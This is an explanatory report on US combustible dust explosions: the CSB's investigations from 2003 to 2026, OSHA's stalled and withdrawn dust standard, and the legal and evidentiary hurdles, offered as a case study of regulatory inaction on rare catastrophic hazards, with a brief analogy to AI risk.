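# Why Regulators Fail to Act on Well-Documented Rare Catastrophic Hazards

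## What is a dust explosion, and which agencies can act on the danger?

A dust explosion is the very rapid burning of fine solid particles suspended in the air of an enclosed space. Sugar, flour, wood, plastic and many metals can all explode this way, and such explosions still kill factory and mill workers in the United States. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes and enforces workplace safety rules. Since 2006 the CSB has been asking OSHA for a binding rule on dust in general industry, which covers most workplaces outside farming, construction and shipping. OSHA has not issued one. Aggregates and Mining Today's *Chemical Safety Board Renews Call for OSHA Standard on Combustible Dust* (2026) covered the latest appeal. Nobody seriously disputes the physics or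 the safeguards, so the case can help explain why a government can know about a danger for decades and still not regulate it. Governments now also hear warnings that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and some of the obstacles that delayed the dust rule may delay their response.

### How dust explodes

Any fire needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition. A dust explosion also needs dispersion and confinement at the same moment, and safety engineers draw the five conditions as a pentagon, as in the CSB's *Combustible Dust Hazard Study* (2006). Dispersion means that the particles hang in the air, so oxygen surrounds each one and flame spreads quickly between them. Confinement means that a wall, a duct or the casing of a machine holds in the hot gas, so pressure builds. If either is missing, the dust can still burn but will not explode. The cloud must also be dense enough to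 carry a flame, and engineers call the lowest such density the minimum explosible concentration. Some accounts list only four conditions. OSHA's (2003) review of its grain elevator rule does so because it counts dust as fuel whether the dust is layered or airborne.

Fineness matters because burning happens at the surface. For a round particle, surface area per gram is inversely proportional to diameter, so grinding a material ten times finer exposes ten times as much surface to oxygen. According to OSHA, this is why aluminium and iron, which do not burn in larger pieces, can explode as powder. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body that writes fire-safety codes, put the upper limit for a combustible dust at 420 microns across. A grain of table salt, which is not combustible at any size, measures a little over 100 microns. The resin powder that blew up a Kentucky factory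 in 2003 measured 10 to 50 microns, about as fine as talc.

Combustible dusts also differ in how easily they ignite and how violently they burn. Laboratories measure ease of ignition by the smallest spark energy that will ignite a dust cloud (the minimum ignition energy). The usual index of violence is K<sub>St</sub>, the fastest rate of pressure rise in a closed test vessel multiplied by the cube root of the vessel's volume, which lets engineers compare tests in vessels of different sizes. Moisture, particle shape and temperature all affect the results. A single rule for combustible dust therefore has to cover many materials that behave differently.

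Later blasts in a plant often cause more deaths than the first. A primary explosion happens where a dust cloud has already formed, typically inside a piece of equipment such as a dust collector. Its pressure wave shakes settled dust off floors, beams and ductwork into the air, where the flame ignites it. This secondary explosion can set off others. Because secondary explosions are fueled by dust that has settled around the building, a weak primary explosion can lead to very powerful secondary ones. The chain can also start with something other than a dust explosion, as the CSB found at three of the plants it reviewed.

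Jones, writing about grain elevators, cites measurements that Palmer reported in 1973: about 2 pounds per square inch in primary explosions and more than 80 in secondary ones. Those figures are old and third-hand, but casualty records also suggest that secondary explosions are more destructive. According to OSHA, an early-1980s study by the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on scientific questions, found that secondary explosions accounted for 85% of the deaths, 91% of the injuries and 96% of the property loss in grain elevator explosions. Elevators have shafts, tunnels and galleries, so these percentages would not apply exactly to a sugar refinery or a foundry. However, the CSB similarly concluded that secondary explosions caused much of the harm in the recent general industry disasters it studied.

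A layer of dust on a roof beam has oxygen around it and walls on every side, but it cannot explode until something throws it into the air. It can lie undisturbed for years, according to the CSB's *Combustible Dust Safety* (2018). Meanwhile the plant runs normally, and each year without an explosion makes it look safer. At West Pharmaceutical Services in North Carolina, staff kept the visible production areas extremely clean while fine polyethylene powder settled above a suspended ceiling, where few employees knew about it. In January 2003 it exploded and killed six people. The CSB estimated that the layer was mostly less than a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep. Much thinner layers can be enough for an explosion, and the NFPA's warning level is 1/32 of an inch (under 1 mm) over 5% of a room's surface area.

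A small accident at a wooden country grain elevator shows how a layer of dust becomes a cloud. Regulatory inspectors had ordered the owners to install a lamp in a pit beneath the work floor. Nobody had cleaned the pit for probably a month, and dust had buried the lamp while it was switched on. According to an Academy panel's reconstruction in the National Academies' *Investigations*, the hot lamp started only a smouldering fire in the dust. Then a firefighter sprayed the pit with a fine mist of water, which lofted burning and unburned dust together. A ball of flame shot out, and one of the six people standing around the pit was hurt as he ran.

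The safeguards follow from the five conditions. Plants can seldom do without oxygen, and sparks are hard to rule out, so most of the advice is about keeping dust from leaking, collecting it, sealing the places nobody can clean, and sweeping or vacuuming the rest without stirring up a cloud. Vents, suppression systems and isolation valves limit the damage when these measures fail.

### Who can do what

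Congress created the CSB through the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, and the agency began work in 1998. It is small, with five seats that the President fills with the Senate's consent and a budget of around $14 million, according to The Spokesman-Review. After a serious accident, its investigators can enter the site, take samples and compel testimony. They then publish the cause and recommend changes to those who could make them, from the company to a federal regulator. The statute, which appears in the CSB's *Legislative Authority*, lets the Board include a proposed rule in its reports. No other agency may vet those reports before they reach Congress, so the Board is free to criticize regulators.

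The Board cannot make anyone comply, and it issues no citations or fines. After a 2021 explosion at a resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, the company did not answer the Board's letters, including one that arrived after the company had pleaded guilty to a federal criminal charge over the accident, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026).

A National Academies panel found that when OSHA investigated grain elevator explosions, its inspectors looked mainly for code violations and only secondarily for the cause. The panel argued that people at the site treat an enforcement agency as an adversary, so any permanent investigator should be autonomous, like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. Under that design, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has expertise but no power to make or enforce rules. Arguments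 in 2025 for abolishing the CSB included the complaint, quoted in The Spokesman-Review, that it recommends policies it has "no authority to create or enforce". Congress funded it for fiscal year 2026 anyway, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026). In April 2026 the White House asked again to close it, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration wants to cut OSHA and MSHA budgets* (2026).

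OSHA, part of the Department of Labor, has the powers that the CSB lacks. It writes binding safety rules, called standards, inspects workplaces and fines employers. But it is spread thin. Its enforcement director, Galassi (2013), told the CSB in *Statement of Thomas Galassi* that OSHA and its state partners regulate more than 8 million workplaces. OSHA has had a standard for grain handling since 1987. For dust in most other industries, it relies on scattered requirements about housekeeping and electrical equipment, and on the General Duty Clause, Section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires every employer to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The clause applies where no specific standard does, but it is laborious to use because OSHA must show in each case that the hazard existed, that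 the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to kill or seriously injure, and that a feasible remedy was available. A specific standard settles most of those points in advance.

The NFPA, a private association, has written detailed technical standards on dust, including NFPA 654 for manufacturing and processing in general and NFPA 484 for metals. Its committees write these consensus standards, which are not binding until a state or local government adopts them into its fire code. Some governments have adopted them, some with amendments, and others have not. The CSB concluded in 2006 that no federal body can require a state to adopt or enforce a fire code. That is a large part of why it turned to OSHA, which can impose one rule nationally.

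The fourth body is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, which reviews drafts of significant federal rules under a 1993 executive order. OSHA would have to send it a draft dust standard before publishing the proposal and again before making the rule final, and the reviewers could send the draft back.

### A duty to reply, and the Board's labels

The Clean Air Act gives the CSB one way to press OSHA. When the Board sends the Secretary of Labor a recommendation, the Secretary must respond formally in writing within 180 days. The response must state whether the Secretary will start a rulemaking or issue orders to carry out the recommendation in full or in part, or will decline, and it must give reasons for any refusal, partial acceptance or change of schedule. Reliable Plant's *CSB approves final report on combustible dust hazards* noted at the time that this duty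 covered the 2006 dust recommendations. The Secretary does not have to act on a recommendation and can comply fully by declining with reasons.

Even the requirement to reply to the Board has been hard to enforce. The Board sent OSHA recommendations on reactive chemicals in September 2002. By April 2003, OSHA had missed the deadline and still not responded, and EHS Today's *OSHA Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline* (2003) observed that nobody was likely to collect any penalty.

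What the Board can do afterwards is keep score in public. Its members vote to give each recommendation a status, and the CSB's *Board Order 022* defines them. These are the ones that matter most for dust:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open – Awaiting Response | The recipient has not yet replied in substance, or the Board has not yet judged the reply |
| Open – Acceptable Response | The recipient plans action that would meet the aim, with a timetable |
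| Open – Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or has not answered, but the Board thinks it may still persuade them |
| Closed – Acceptable Action | The recipient did what the Board asked |
| Closed – Unacceptable Action | The recipient did not, and the Board has stopped expecting it to |
| Closed – Reconsidered/Superseded | The Board accepted the recipient's objections, or replaced the recommendation with a newer one |

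If a recipient does not respond, the Board's staff send a reminder after 90 days and propose the "unacceptable" label after 270. They generally expect a recipient to finish within three to five years, though the order allows regulators longer. Whether a recommendation stays open depends partly on whether the Board thinks the recipient may still act. When the Board voted in 2013 to mark OSHA's responses on dust and other hazards "open-unacceptable", its chair said they stayed open because OSHA had said it might consider action in future, according to ISHN's *OSHA gets a failing grade from CSB*.

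A closed recommendation does not always mean that the agency acted. After a sugar refinery explosion in Georgia killed 14 workers in 2008, the CSB urged OSHA to move quickly on a dust standard. The CSB closed that recommendation as superseded in November 2023, and its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) records that OSHA "never issued a standard". The replacement came a week later, with the status "awaiting response", and asks for a more detailed standard covering every industry that handles combustible dust.

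### What "rare", "catastrophic" and "well-documented" mean

Dust fires and explosions are rare. The CSB counted at least 281 in general industry between 1980 and 2005, or about eleven a year, across 44 states and many trades. They killed 119 people, between four and five a year. Galassi put all workplace deaths at more than 4,500 a year in 2013, so dust accounts for about one in a thousand.

Catastrophic here means killing many people in one event. Most of the 281 incidents were not catastrophic in this sense. The CSB classed seven explosions in the decade before its study as catastrophic. These killed several people and did economic damage to the surrounding towns. Each affected a factory and its neighbourhood, so the losses were far smaller than those people have in mind when they use the word about AI.

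A hazard is well-documented when investigators know how it causes harm and engineers know how to prevent it. Combustible dust clearly meets both conditions. OSHA's *Status Report on Combustible Dust National Emphasis Program* (2009) called dust fires and explosions a long-recognised major industrial hazard, although the CSB found that managers and workers at the plants it studied were often unaware of the danger. The CSB concluded that if the three plants that exploded in 2003 had followed the NFPA's codes, the explosions would not have happened or would have done much less damage. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board investigation focuses on combustible dust* reported that the Board's chair called dust "a well-known – and completely avoidable – hazard" after a wood-dust explosion at a biofuels plant in Nebraska. A hazard can be well-documented even when the count of incidents is incomplete,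 as it is for dust: the CSB compiled its 281 incidents from several databases and presented the total as a minimum.

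## What did investigators recommend after each explosion, and what happened?

The CSB took up combustible dust because of three factory explosions that killed 14 people in 2003. On 29 January, an explosion at West Pharmaceutical Services in Kinston, North Carolina, which made rubber stoppers for medical use, killed six people, injured 38 and put hundreds of people out of work. Three weeks later, an explosion at CTA Acoustics in Corbin, Kentucky, killed seven and injured 37, by the CSB's count. That factory made fibreglass insulation for cars, and the fuel was dust from the resin that bound the fibreglass into mats. According to the CSB's *Investigations with findings related to combustible dust*, flames from a malfunctioning oven probably ignited it. On 29 October, explosions at the Hayes Lemmerz plant in Huntington, Indiana, which cast aluminium wheels, severely burned two workers, one of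 whom died. Aluminium dust had built up there as a by-product.

The three plants were in unrelated industries, and their dusts were a plastic, a resin and a metal, so the Board widened its inquiry into a national study, which counted 281 dust incidents over 25 years. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2016) lists four requests the Board made to OSHA when it published the study on 9 November 2006: a dust standard for general industry; a revision of the Hazard Communication Standard, the rule on warning workers about dangerous materials, so that it clearly covered dust; better training for inspectors; and a special inspection programme for dust.

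According to Morrison's *'Entirely preventable'*, Board member John Bresland voted against asking for a standard because he thought preventing dust explosions was more a matter of education.

OSHA eventually did three of the four. It provided the training, and on 18 October 2007 it started a National Emphasis Program, under which inspectors targeted plants that made or handled combustible dust. The warnings took longer. OSHA's revised Hazard Communication Standard, which took effect in May 2012, gave combustible dust its own hazard class. In February 2016 OSHA added guidance on describing dust hazards in safety data sheets, which suppliers send with hazardous materials. The CSB closed the request as "acceptable action" in April 2016, more than nine years after making it. OSHA was already rewriting the Hazard Communication Standard to match a United Nations system for classifying chemicals,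 so it did not have to start a rulemaking for dust alone, whereas changing the general industry standard did require one.

### Imperial Sugar, 2008

On 7 February 2008 sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Port Wentworth, Georgia. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) called it the worst dust explosion it had investigated. The company had recently enclosed a conveyor belt beneath the sugar silos, and dust built up inside the enclosure until it reached an explosive concentration. The CSB could not establish what ignited it. The first blast set off secondary explosions through the refinery, where the sugar on the floor was sometimes knee-deep. Eight workers died at the scene and six more in hospital. The CSB's documents list 36 injured in some places and 38 in others.

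The investigators blamed conveying equipment that let dust escape, poor housekeeping, inadequate evacuation plans and the lack of a regulation. The refinery had less excuse for ignorance than West Pharmaceutical, because the sugar industry had known about dust explosions for nearly a century. But workers there had quickly put out earlier small fires, and even small explosions. John Vorderbrueggen, the CSB's investigator, told reporters that "sometimes we take the wrong lesson from what happens and what doesn't happen".

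OSHA announced on 29 April 2009 that it would write a dust rule, five months before the Board finished its report. So although the Board had its strongest case for urgency, its 24 September report asked OSHA only to "proceed expeditiously" with the rule it had already promised. The Board could have urged an emergency standard, which takes effect without the usual public process. It reasonably decided against that in 2009, partly because courts had rejected most of OSHA's earlier emergency standards and partly because the ordinary rulemaking was already under way.

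Bresland had changed his mind by then. He was now the Board's chairman and had walked through the wreckage at Port Wentworth. According to Morrison, Bresland still thought education was important, but he told reporters that a standard was necessary because some plants would never understand how bad an explosion could be. A day after the report, OSHA sent the White House budget office a draft for review. This was almost certainly the advance notice, an optional early step in which an agency asks the public for information before proposing a rule. OSHA published the notice on 21 October 2009.

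### Metal dust, 2010 and 2011

OSHA was still gathering information when two metal plants had fatal accidents. On 9 December 2010 an explosion at AL Solutions in New Cumberland, West Virginia, killed three workers who were processing titanium powder. The Hoeganaes plant in Gallatin, Tennessee, which made powdered iron, then had three accidents in four months. The first killed two workers on 31 January 2011, the second injured one on 29 March, and the third killed three on 27 May.

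Hydrogen played a part in the third accident. Hoeganaes ran hydrogen pipes through a trench that also drained hot cooling water from its furnaces, and the water slowly corroded the pipes. The company had no procedure for inspecting the pipes there. The Board classed all three accidents as flash fires, in which a dust cloud burns rapidly without building up the pressure of an explosion. The fires killed five people, so a rule covering only explosions would have left out a deadly part of the hazard.

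In December 2011, after investigating Hoeganaes, the Board recommended that any dust standard cover metal dusts and that OSHA propose the standard within one year. The 2009 request had asked only that OSHA act "expeditiously". OSHA missed the one-year deadline. None of the Board's four dust recommendations pending with OSHA in 2013 came from the AL Solutions investigation, though a standard that covered metal dusts would have applied to a titanium plant like AL Solutions.

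In October 2012 a flash fire burned seven workers at a US Ink plant in East Rutherford, New Jersey. The company had just replaced a worn-out scrubber with a dust collection system meant to make dust easier to manage. While workers were starting up the system, a mixture of hydrocarbons and dust built up in the new ductwork and ignited spontaneously.

### The vote of July 2013

By 25 July 2013 the Board had waited almost seven years for the standard. At a public meeting in Washington that day, it voted to call OSHA's responses to seven recommendations "unacceptable". These included its four dust recommendations: the original 2006 request, one made after Imperial Sugar and two made after Hoeganaes. The Board also made the dust standard the first entry on a new list of "Most Wanted" safety improvements, for which it would campaign harder.

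The other three recommendations concerned different hazards (CSB, 2013). Two asked for changes to OSHA's Process Safety Management standard, which governs plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The Board made the first in 2002, after a storage tank exploded at a Delaware refinery, and the second in 2007, after explosions killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery. The third, made in 2010, asked for a rule on fuel gas after explosions at a food factory in North Carolina and a power plant in Connecticut. OSHA was slow to act on all three, so at least part of the delay probably had little to do with dust.

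Thomas Galassi, OSHA's enforcement director, said at the meeting that the agency "strongly agrees that the best course of action is a federal regulation", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. OSHA had announced plans for a dust rule more than four years earlier but still had not proposed one when the Board gave it the "unacceptable" label.

### The rulemaking calendar

OSHA had proposed nothing because it never got past a consultation with small firms. Before it proposes a rule likely to significantly affect many small businesses, OSHA must convene a panel to hear from them. It publishes target dates for such steps in the regulatory agenda, a twice-yearly public list of the rules each federal agency is working on. CSB's *Rulemaking Watch* recorded each change to the panel's target date, and the CSB's timeline of dust events gives the exact days of the meetings.

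| When | What OSHA did | Date then set for the small business panel |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2009 | Announced a comprehensive dust rulemaking | – |
| 21 October 2009 | Published the advance notice | – |
| 14 December 2009 | Held a stakeholder meeting in Washington | – |
| 17 February 2010 | Held a stakeholder meeting in Atlanta | – |
| 21 April 2010 | Held a stakeholder meeting in Chicago | – |
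| 28 June 2010 | Held a stakeholder meeting online | – |
| Spring and autumn 2010 | Issued two agendas with the same date | April 2011 |
| 13 May 2011 | Held an expert forum | – |
| Later agendas, up to 2014 | Moved the panel five times | December 2011, October 2013, November 2013, April 2014, December 2014 |
| November 2014 | Downgraded the rule to "long-term action" | February 2016 |
| May 2015 | Returned the rule to the "pre-rule stage" | February 2016 |
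| November 2015 | Moved the panel again | August 2016 |
| Spring 2016 | Moved the panel again | October 2016 |
| 30 March 2017 | Withdrew the rule | None |

OSHA was busy for the first two years, holding four stakeholder meetings in about six months and convening its expert forum two weeks before the last Hoeganaes accident. After the forum, the CSB's record contains little except eight new target dates for the panel. The last, October 2016, was five and a half years after the original target of April 2011. In each agenda whose timing is known, the panel was at most about 15 months away, so anyone who read only one would have thought it was close.

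OSHA withdrew the rule almost eight years after announcing it, citing resource constraints and other priorities. Some of the Board's documents date the withdrawal to the summer of 2017, probably because the agenda that recorded it came out then.

People kept dying in dust accidents while OSHA delayed the rule. CSB's *Dust Incidents* lists 105 fires and explosions between 2006 and 2017, which killed 59 people and injured 303. Of these, 69 incidents and 36 deaths occurred after the rule was announced and before it was withdrawn. A rule would not have prevented all of them. For instance, six people died at a grain company in Kansas, and OSHA already had a standard for grain handling. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because the Board's staff did not search every public database.

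The Board did not investigate in depth the accidents that caused 32 of the 59 deaths on the list. Those accidents usually killed one or two people each. The list also includes another dust incident at CTA Acoustics, which injured four people in March 2007, four years after the explosion that killed seven in Corbin.

### Didion Milling and the thirteen elements

Two months after OSHA withdrew the rule, on the night of 31 May 2017, Didion Milling's corn mill in Cambria, Wisconsin, exploded. Workers had smelled something odd or seen smoke, probably from a "smoldering nest", a clump of dust burning slowly inside the grinding process. The nest set off an explosion in the milling equipment, and secondary explosions spread through the mill's buildings, some of which collapsed. Of the 19 people on shift, five died and the other 14 were hurt. The CSB put the property damage at $15.37 million.

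The mill's workers had come to treat smouldering fires as routine, much as small fires at Imperial Sugar had seemed harmless because somebody always put them out. Didion had not carried out a dust hazard analysis, a systematic search for places where dust could burn or explode. One of the mill's dust filters had neither vents nor a suppression system. *Site of 2017 Combustible Dust Explosions Implements CSB Recommendations* (2026), from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, adds that connections between processes let explosions travel through the plant.

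The Board issued a "Call to Action" in October 2018, asking companies, regulators, unions and workers how they managed dust. It published its final report on 6 December 2023, six and a half years after the explosion. The report included three recommendations to OSHA. In one, the Board asked for a programme of follow-up inspections at plants where inspectors had found dust hazards and could not tell whether the company had fixed them. In another, it updated its request for a standard.

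The Board now wanted the standard to cover every industry that handles combustible dust and to follow the NFPA's current codes, including those for food, metals, sulphur and wood. It also listed thirteen elements that the standard must contain at a minimum. The recommendation only names these elements, so the explanations here give their usual meanings in safety engineering.

| Element | Usual meaning |
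|---|---|
| Hazard recognition | Knowing which materials on the site can burn or explode as dust |
| Dust hazard analysis | Searching the plant for places where dust could ignite, and for missing safeguards |
| Management of change | Reviewing safety before altering equipment, materials or procedures |
| Incident investigation | Finding out why fires and near misses happened, including small ones |
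| Engineering controls | Dust collectors, explosion vents, suppression systems and similar equipment |
| Building design | Construction that gives dust fewer places to settle and limits the damage from a blast |
| Fugitive dust management | Controlling and cleaning up dust that escapes from equipment |
| Operating procedures | Written instructions for running equipment and shutting it down |
| Process safety information | Technical data about the materials and machinery |
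| External audit management | Following up what outside auditors find |
| Training | Teaching workers about the hazard and the safeguards |
| Emergency response | Plans for raising the alarm, evacuating and fighting fires |
| Personal protective equipment | Flame-resistant clothing and other gear |

Several of these address earlier failures. A review of changes should have caught the danger in Imperial Sugar's newly enclosed conveyor, and it would have applied to US Ink's new dust collector. Investigating small fires might have shown Imperial Sugar and Didion that the fires were warnings. The Board pointed out in a video covered by Safety+Health that even the grain handling standard does not require change reviews, incident investigations or dust hazard analyses.

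The Board replaced its four earlier dust recommendations with this one, explaining that it would protect workers more comprehensively, which seems right. The switch also made OSHA's record look better, although OSHA had done nothing in the meantime to earn the change. In 2013 all four recommendations were labeled "unacceptable", while the replacement began as "awaiting response". When the Board closed the Imperial Sugar recommendation in November 2023, it noted that a dust rule was on neither OSHA's current agenda nor its list of long-term actions.

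The NFPA responded more quickly. The Board had found that the NFPA's guidelines exempted some equipment, so an analysis that followed them might have missed the dust inside the equipment where the Didion accident began. In December 2024, a year after the Board's report, the NFPA published NFPA 660, which merges several of its dust codes into one. AIHA (2026) reported that the new code removes those exemptions and calls for hazard assessments of all processes. Like its predecessors, it is not binding until a government adopts it.

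### Fremont, Searsmont and the position in late 2026

On July 23, 2025, a dust explosion at Panhandle Milling, a flour mill in Dawn, Texas, killed one person and injured three. Six days later, a dust explosion at Horizon Biofuels in Fremont, Nebraska, killed three people. Purdue University's *Agricultural Dust Explosions in 2025* counted seven explosions that year, two fewer than in 2024. Such explosions killed four people in 2025, after killing no one from 2022 through 2024. With so few explosions, the number of deaths in a single year is a poor measure of the risk.

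Horizon Biofuels had five employees and ground scrap wood into a fine meal, which it pressed into heating pellets in a converted grain mill from the early 1970s. According to CSB's *Fatal Combustible Wood Dust Explosion And Fire at Horizon Biofuels Facility* (2025), a large puff of dust or smoke came out of windows near the top of the mill's tower shortly before noon. Flames followed within seconds, and then a large explosion brought down part of the building. The day shift operator had brought his daughters, aged eight and twelve, to work because one of them had medical appointments that afternoon. They were waiting in the break room, which collapsed. Their father survived the blast and phoned his wife to say he was pinned down. Witnesses tried to rescue him but could not get him out. Emergency crews could not safely enter until the next day, when they recovered all three bodies.

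The Board's preliminary view is that a large release of wood dust ignited. According to CSB's *Horizon Biofuels Explosions*, its investigation was still under way as of August 2026, and it had made no new recommendation to OSHA from the case. In February 2025, before the explosion, someone complained that wood dust was blowing onto neighbouring properties, and state environmental inspectors found it covering vehicles parked outside the plant. According to EHS Today's *OSHA Fines Horizon Biofuels Inc. Nearly $148,000 for 2025 Fatal Explosion* (2026), the inspectors did not tell OSHA because the plant was not running when they visited and they were responsible only for outside air. The company told the CSB that it had shut down temporarily, repaired a dust-control device, and restarted.

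The Board made its latest public appeal on 4 February 2026, when it released its video about Didion. Board member Sylvia Johnson called robust regulation "absolutely essential" to preventing more such accidents (CSB, 2026). Six days later OSHA cited Horizon Biofuels for dust build-up, missing fall protection and failure to guard against ignition sources, and proposed $147,542 in penalties (OSHA, *US Department of Labor cites Horizon Biofuels for willful, serious safety violations*, 2026). OSHA had not begun a new rulemaking.

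On 15 May 2026 a silo of wood shavings and sawdust caught fire at Robbins Lumber in Searsmont, Maine. The silo was an oxygen-limiting type, sealed to keep air out. Firefighters put a hose into an opening near the base and sprayed water inside. The fire seemed to be under control when, at 11 o'clock, the silo exploded and shot into the air. One volunteer firefighter died that day, another four weeks later, and the mill's co-owner, Alden Robbins, in early July, according to Insurance Journal's *Co-Owner of Maine Lumber Mill Dies of Injuries From Fire and Explosion* (2026). More than a dozen other people were hurt.

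The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research agency for workplace safety, investigated the firefighters' deaths. Its investigators concluded in *Lumber mill silo fire and subsequent explosion kills two firefighters* (2026) that the water had probably drawn in air and stirred the dust into an explosive cloud, as the firefighter's mist did in the pit of the country grain elevator. The silo's manufacturer had warned against using water, but neither the mill's employees nor the firefighters knew what type of silo it was or that its contents were a combustible dust hazard. The mill's fire plan mentioned wood dust only around electrical equipment. Fire crews had used water successfully on several earlier fires at the mill, all in a conventional silo.

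NIOSH addressed its advice to fire departments, mills and the private bodies that write safety codes. It asked the code writers to require warning labels on silos that hold combustible dust. In four earlier reports, the first from 2004, it had recommended that silo owners put up warning signs themselves. NIOSH did not ask OSHA for a dust rule.

Later that summer the Board closed part of the Didion case. The company was unresponsive at first, but it began cooperating in August 2025 and a year later had carried out all nine recommendations addressed to it. According to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Closes Didion Milling Recommendations* (2026), Didion now has a dust management programme, a dust hazard analysis and new engineered safeguards. AIHA reported on 20 August that all three recommendations to OSHA were still open.

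## How strong was the evidence, and what did the law require it to show?

The CSB based its request for a dust standard mainly on its count of at least 281 incidents from 1980 to 2005, which killed 119 workers and injured 718. But to defend a standard in court, OSHA would have to show how large the risk was and what each affected industry could afford to do about it. In 2009 it asked the public for help with both.

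### How the CSB counted

No federal or state agency kept statistics on dust incidents, so the CSB assembled its list from OSHA's accident records, fire-service databases, technical literature and old news reports. It counted any fire or explosion that burned finely divided solid material and harmed people or property. The list had 281 incidents, and people died in 78 of them. More than half occurred in the food, wood products, chemical and primary metals industries.

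CSB staff left out coal mines and the grain facilities that OSHA's 1987 rule already covered. That made sense for judging whether other industries needed a rule, but it means the 119 deaths were not the national total. The staff also left out transport and non-manufacturing sites such as hospitals and military bases. The definition excluded incidents that harmed nobody, and small incidents seldom reached the databases. The CSB called its list "likely only a small sampling".

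Many early incidents seem to be missing from the list, which has none for 1981, three for 1982 and 28 for 2004. American factories probably did not become that much more dangerous, and the CSB suspected that the earlier years were under-reported. The total also grew as the staff kept looking. At a public hearing in June 2005 they had nearly 200 incidents and about 100 deaths, according to ISHN's *Do dust hazards warrant federal regs*. By the final report, incidents had risen by about 40% and deaths by only about 20%, as one would expect if a death usually leaves a record and a small fire often does not.

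Other counts of incidents differ enormously. A table in OSHA's *Combustible Dust* (2009), the advance notice for the rule, lists 422 incidents from 1980 to 2008. OSHA used the CSB's data up to 2005, and for 2006 to 2008 it used a blog that collected reports of dust explosions. The blog therefore seems to have supplied about 140 incidents, or 47 a year, against the CSB's average of 11. The CSB's *Call to Action* gives only 105 confirmed incidents from 2006 to early 2018. The Combustible Dust Policy Institute's *Fact Sheet* (2013), which appeared on the same blog, put the number in factories at over 500 in 2011 alone. That advocacy group used fire-service records and included incidents that harmed nobody.

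Deaths are steadier, averaging 4.6 a year in the original study and 4.9 a year from 2006 to 2017 in the CSB's later list. They are therefore the better basis for any calculation, although the CSB compiled both lists and could have missed the same kinds of accident each time.

Some of the errors may make the hazard look larger. The 119 deaths include six at a Ford power plant in Michigan in 1999, where natural gas exploded first and coal dust probably fed a second blast. Nobody knows how many of the six would have survived if the building had been free of coal dust. The deaths also cluster late in the period, with 62 of the 119 in the last seven years. No incident on the list before 1999 killed more than two people, and all five incidents that killed five or more happened between 1999 and 2003. Anyone who had looked at the same records in 1998 would have seen about three deaths a year, one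 or two at a time.

### What OSHA did not know

The dozens of questions OSHA published in the advance notice are a fair guide to the evidence it lacked. The most basic gap was the number of plants at risk. OSHA reported 426,000 workplaces with 16 million employees, but it reached those totals by counting every workplace in any industry with at least one recorded dust incident since 1980. Publishing had one incident, so OSHA included all 32,000 publishing workplaces and their million employees. It conceded that some of the workplaces it counted might not have significant dust hazards. It could not assign 42 of the 422 incidents to any industry.

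The same table shows that the danger varies widely by industry. Wet corn milling had 21 incidents among 65 plants, a rate per workplace about 10,000 times that of publishing. An average across the whole table therefore describes few people's actual risk.

OSHA also did not know which dusts to cover, because no definition was generally accepted. Some NFPA codes defined combustible dust by particle size and others did not. NFPA 654 had dropped its 420-micron limit by 2006, since flakes and fibres that do not pass through the sieve can still burn violently. A broad definition risks covering materials that have never exploded in practice, but narrowing it can leave out dangerous dusts. OSHA listed thirteen variables that affect whether a given dust will ignite and burn, including turbulence and how well the particles stick together. It warned that fixed, detailed requirements might not work for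 a hazard like this.

Definitions also matter when an agency tries to enforce a rule. California was the only state with its own dust standard for general industry, and its officials told the CSB they had trouble using it after explosions. The dust they could collect from the floor was generally coarser than the airborne dust that had probably exploded, and courts had made this difference an obstacle to enforcement.

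OSHA also asked employers what each safety feature had cost to install and run, and what a standard would do to their revenue and profits. The decision with the largest effect on cost was whether to make existing plants install new equipment. Almost any plant can start cleaning and controlling sparks quickly, but adding vents and suppression systems may mean rebuilding a production line. NFPA 654 generally exempted existing plants from its equipment requirements unless the local authority judged the risk unacceptable. OSHA had not decided whether to do the same, so it could not have produced a firm cost estimate even with perfect price data.

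### The tests a standard must pass

The requirement to show a significant risk comes from a case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had not shown how many workers would fall ill at the old limit. It reasoned that because no level was known to be safe, the limit should be as low as industry could manage. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). According to the lead opinion, OSHA must first show that a significant risk is more likely than not to exist, and that a standard can remove or reduce it.

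Justice Stevens, who wrote that opinion, said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not count as significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling a vapour significant. He added that OSHA did not need scientific certainty. The agency has since treated a one-in-a-thousand risk of death over a 45-year working life as a useful guide.

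Whether dust meets the yardstick depends heavily on the number of exposed workers, which OSHA did not have. If 4.6 deaths a year are spread across 16 million workers, the risk over a career is about 1 in 78,000. But most of those workers probably never go near a dangerous quantity of dust. If all the deaths occurred among 206,000 of them, about 1.3% of the total, the risk would reach one in a thousand.

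Limiting the calculation to a dusty industry helps only partly. The CSB lists 17 deaths at lumber and wood products plants, and OSHA's table shows roughly 576,000 people working in wood products, which gives a career risk of about 1 in 20,000. In sugar, one accident changes the estimate a lot. The 14 deaths at Imperial Sugar in 2008, spread over 29 years and the 72,600 workers in OSHA's sugar and confectionery groups, alone give a career risk of about 1 in 3,300.

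The court had not set a one-in-a-thousand risk as a minimum, and OSHA has often justified safety rules by the number of deaths and injuries they would prevent. OSHA could probably have supported a finding of significant risk for dust, especially since it had already made one for grain. Opponents would still have asked why the same rule should apply to a furniture shop and a titanium plant.

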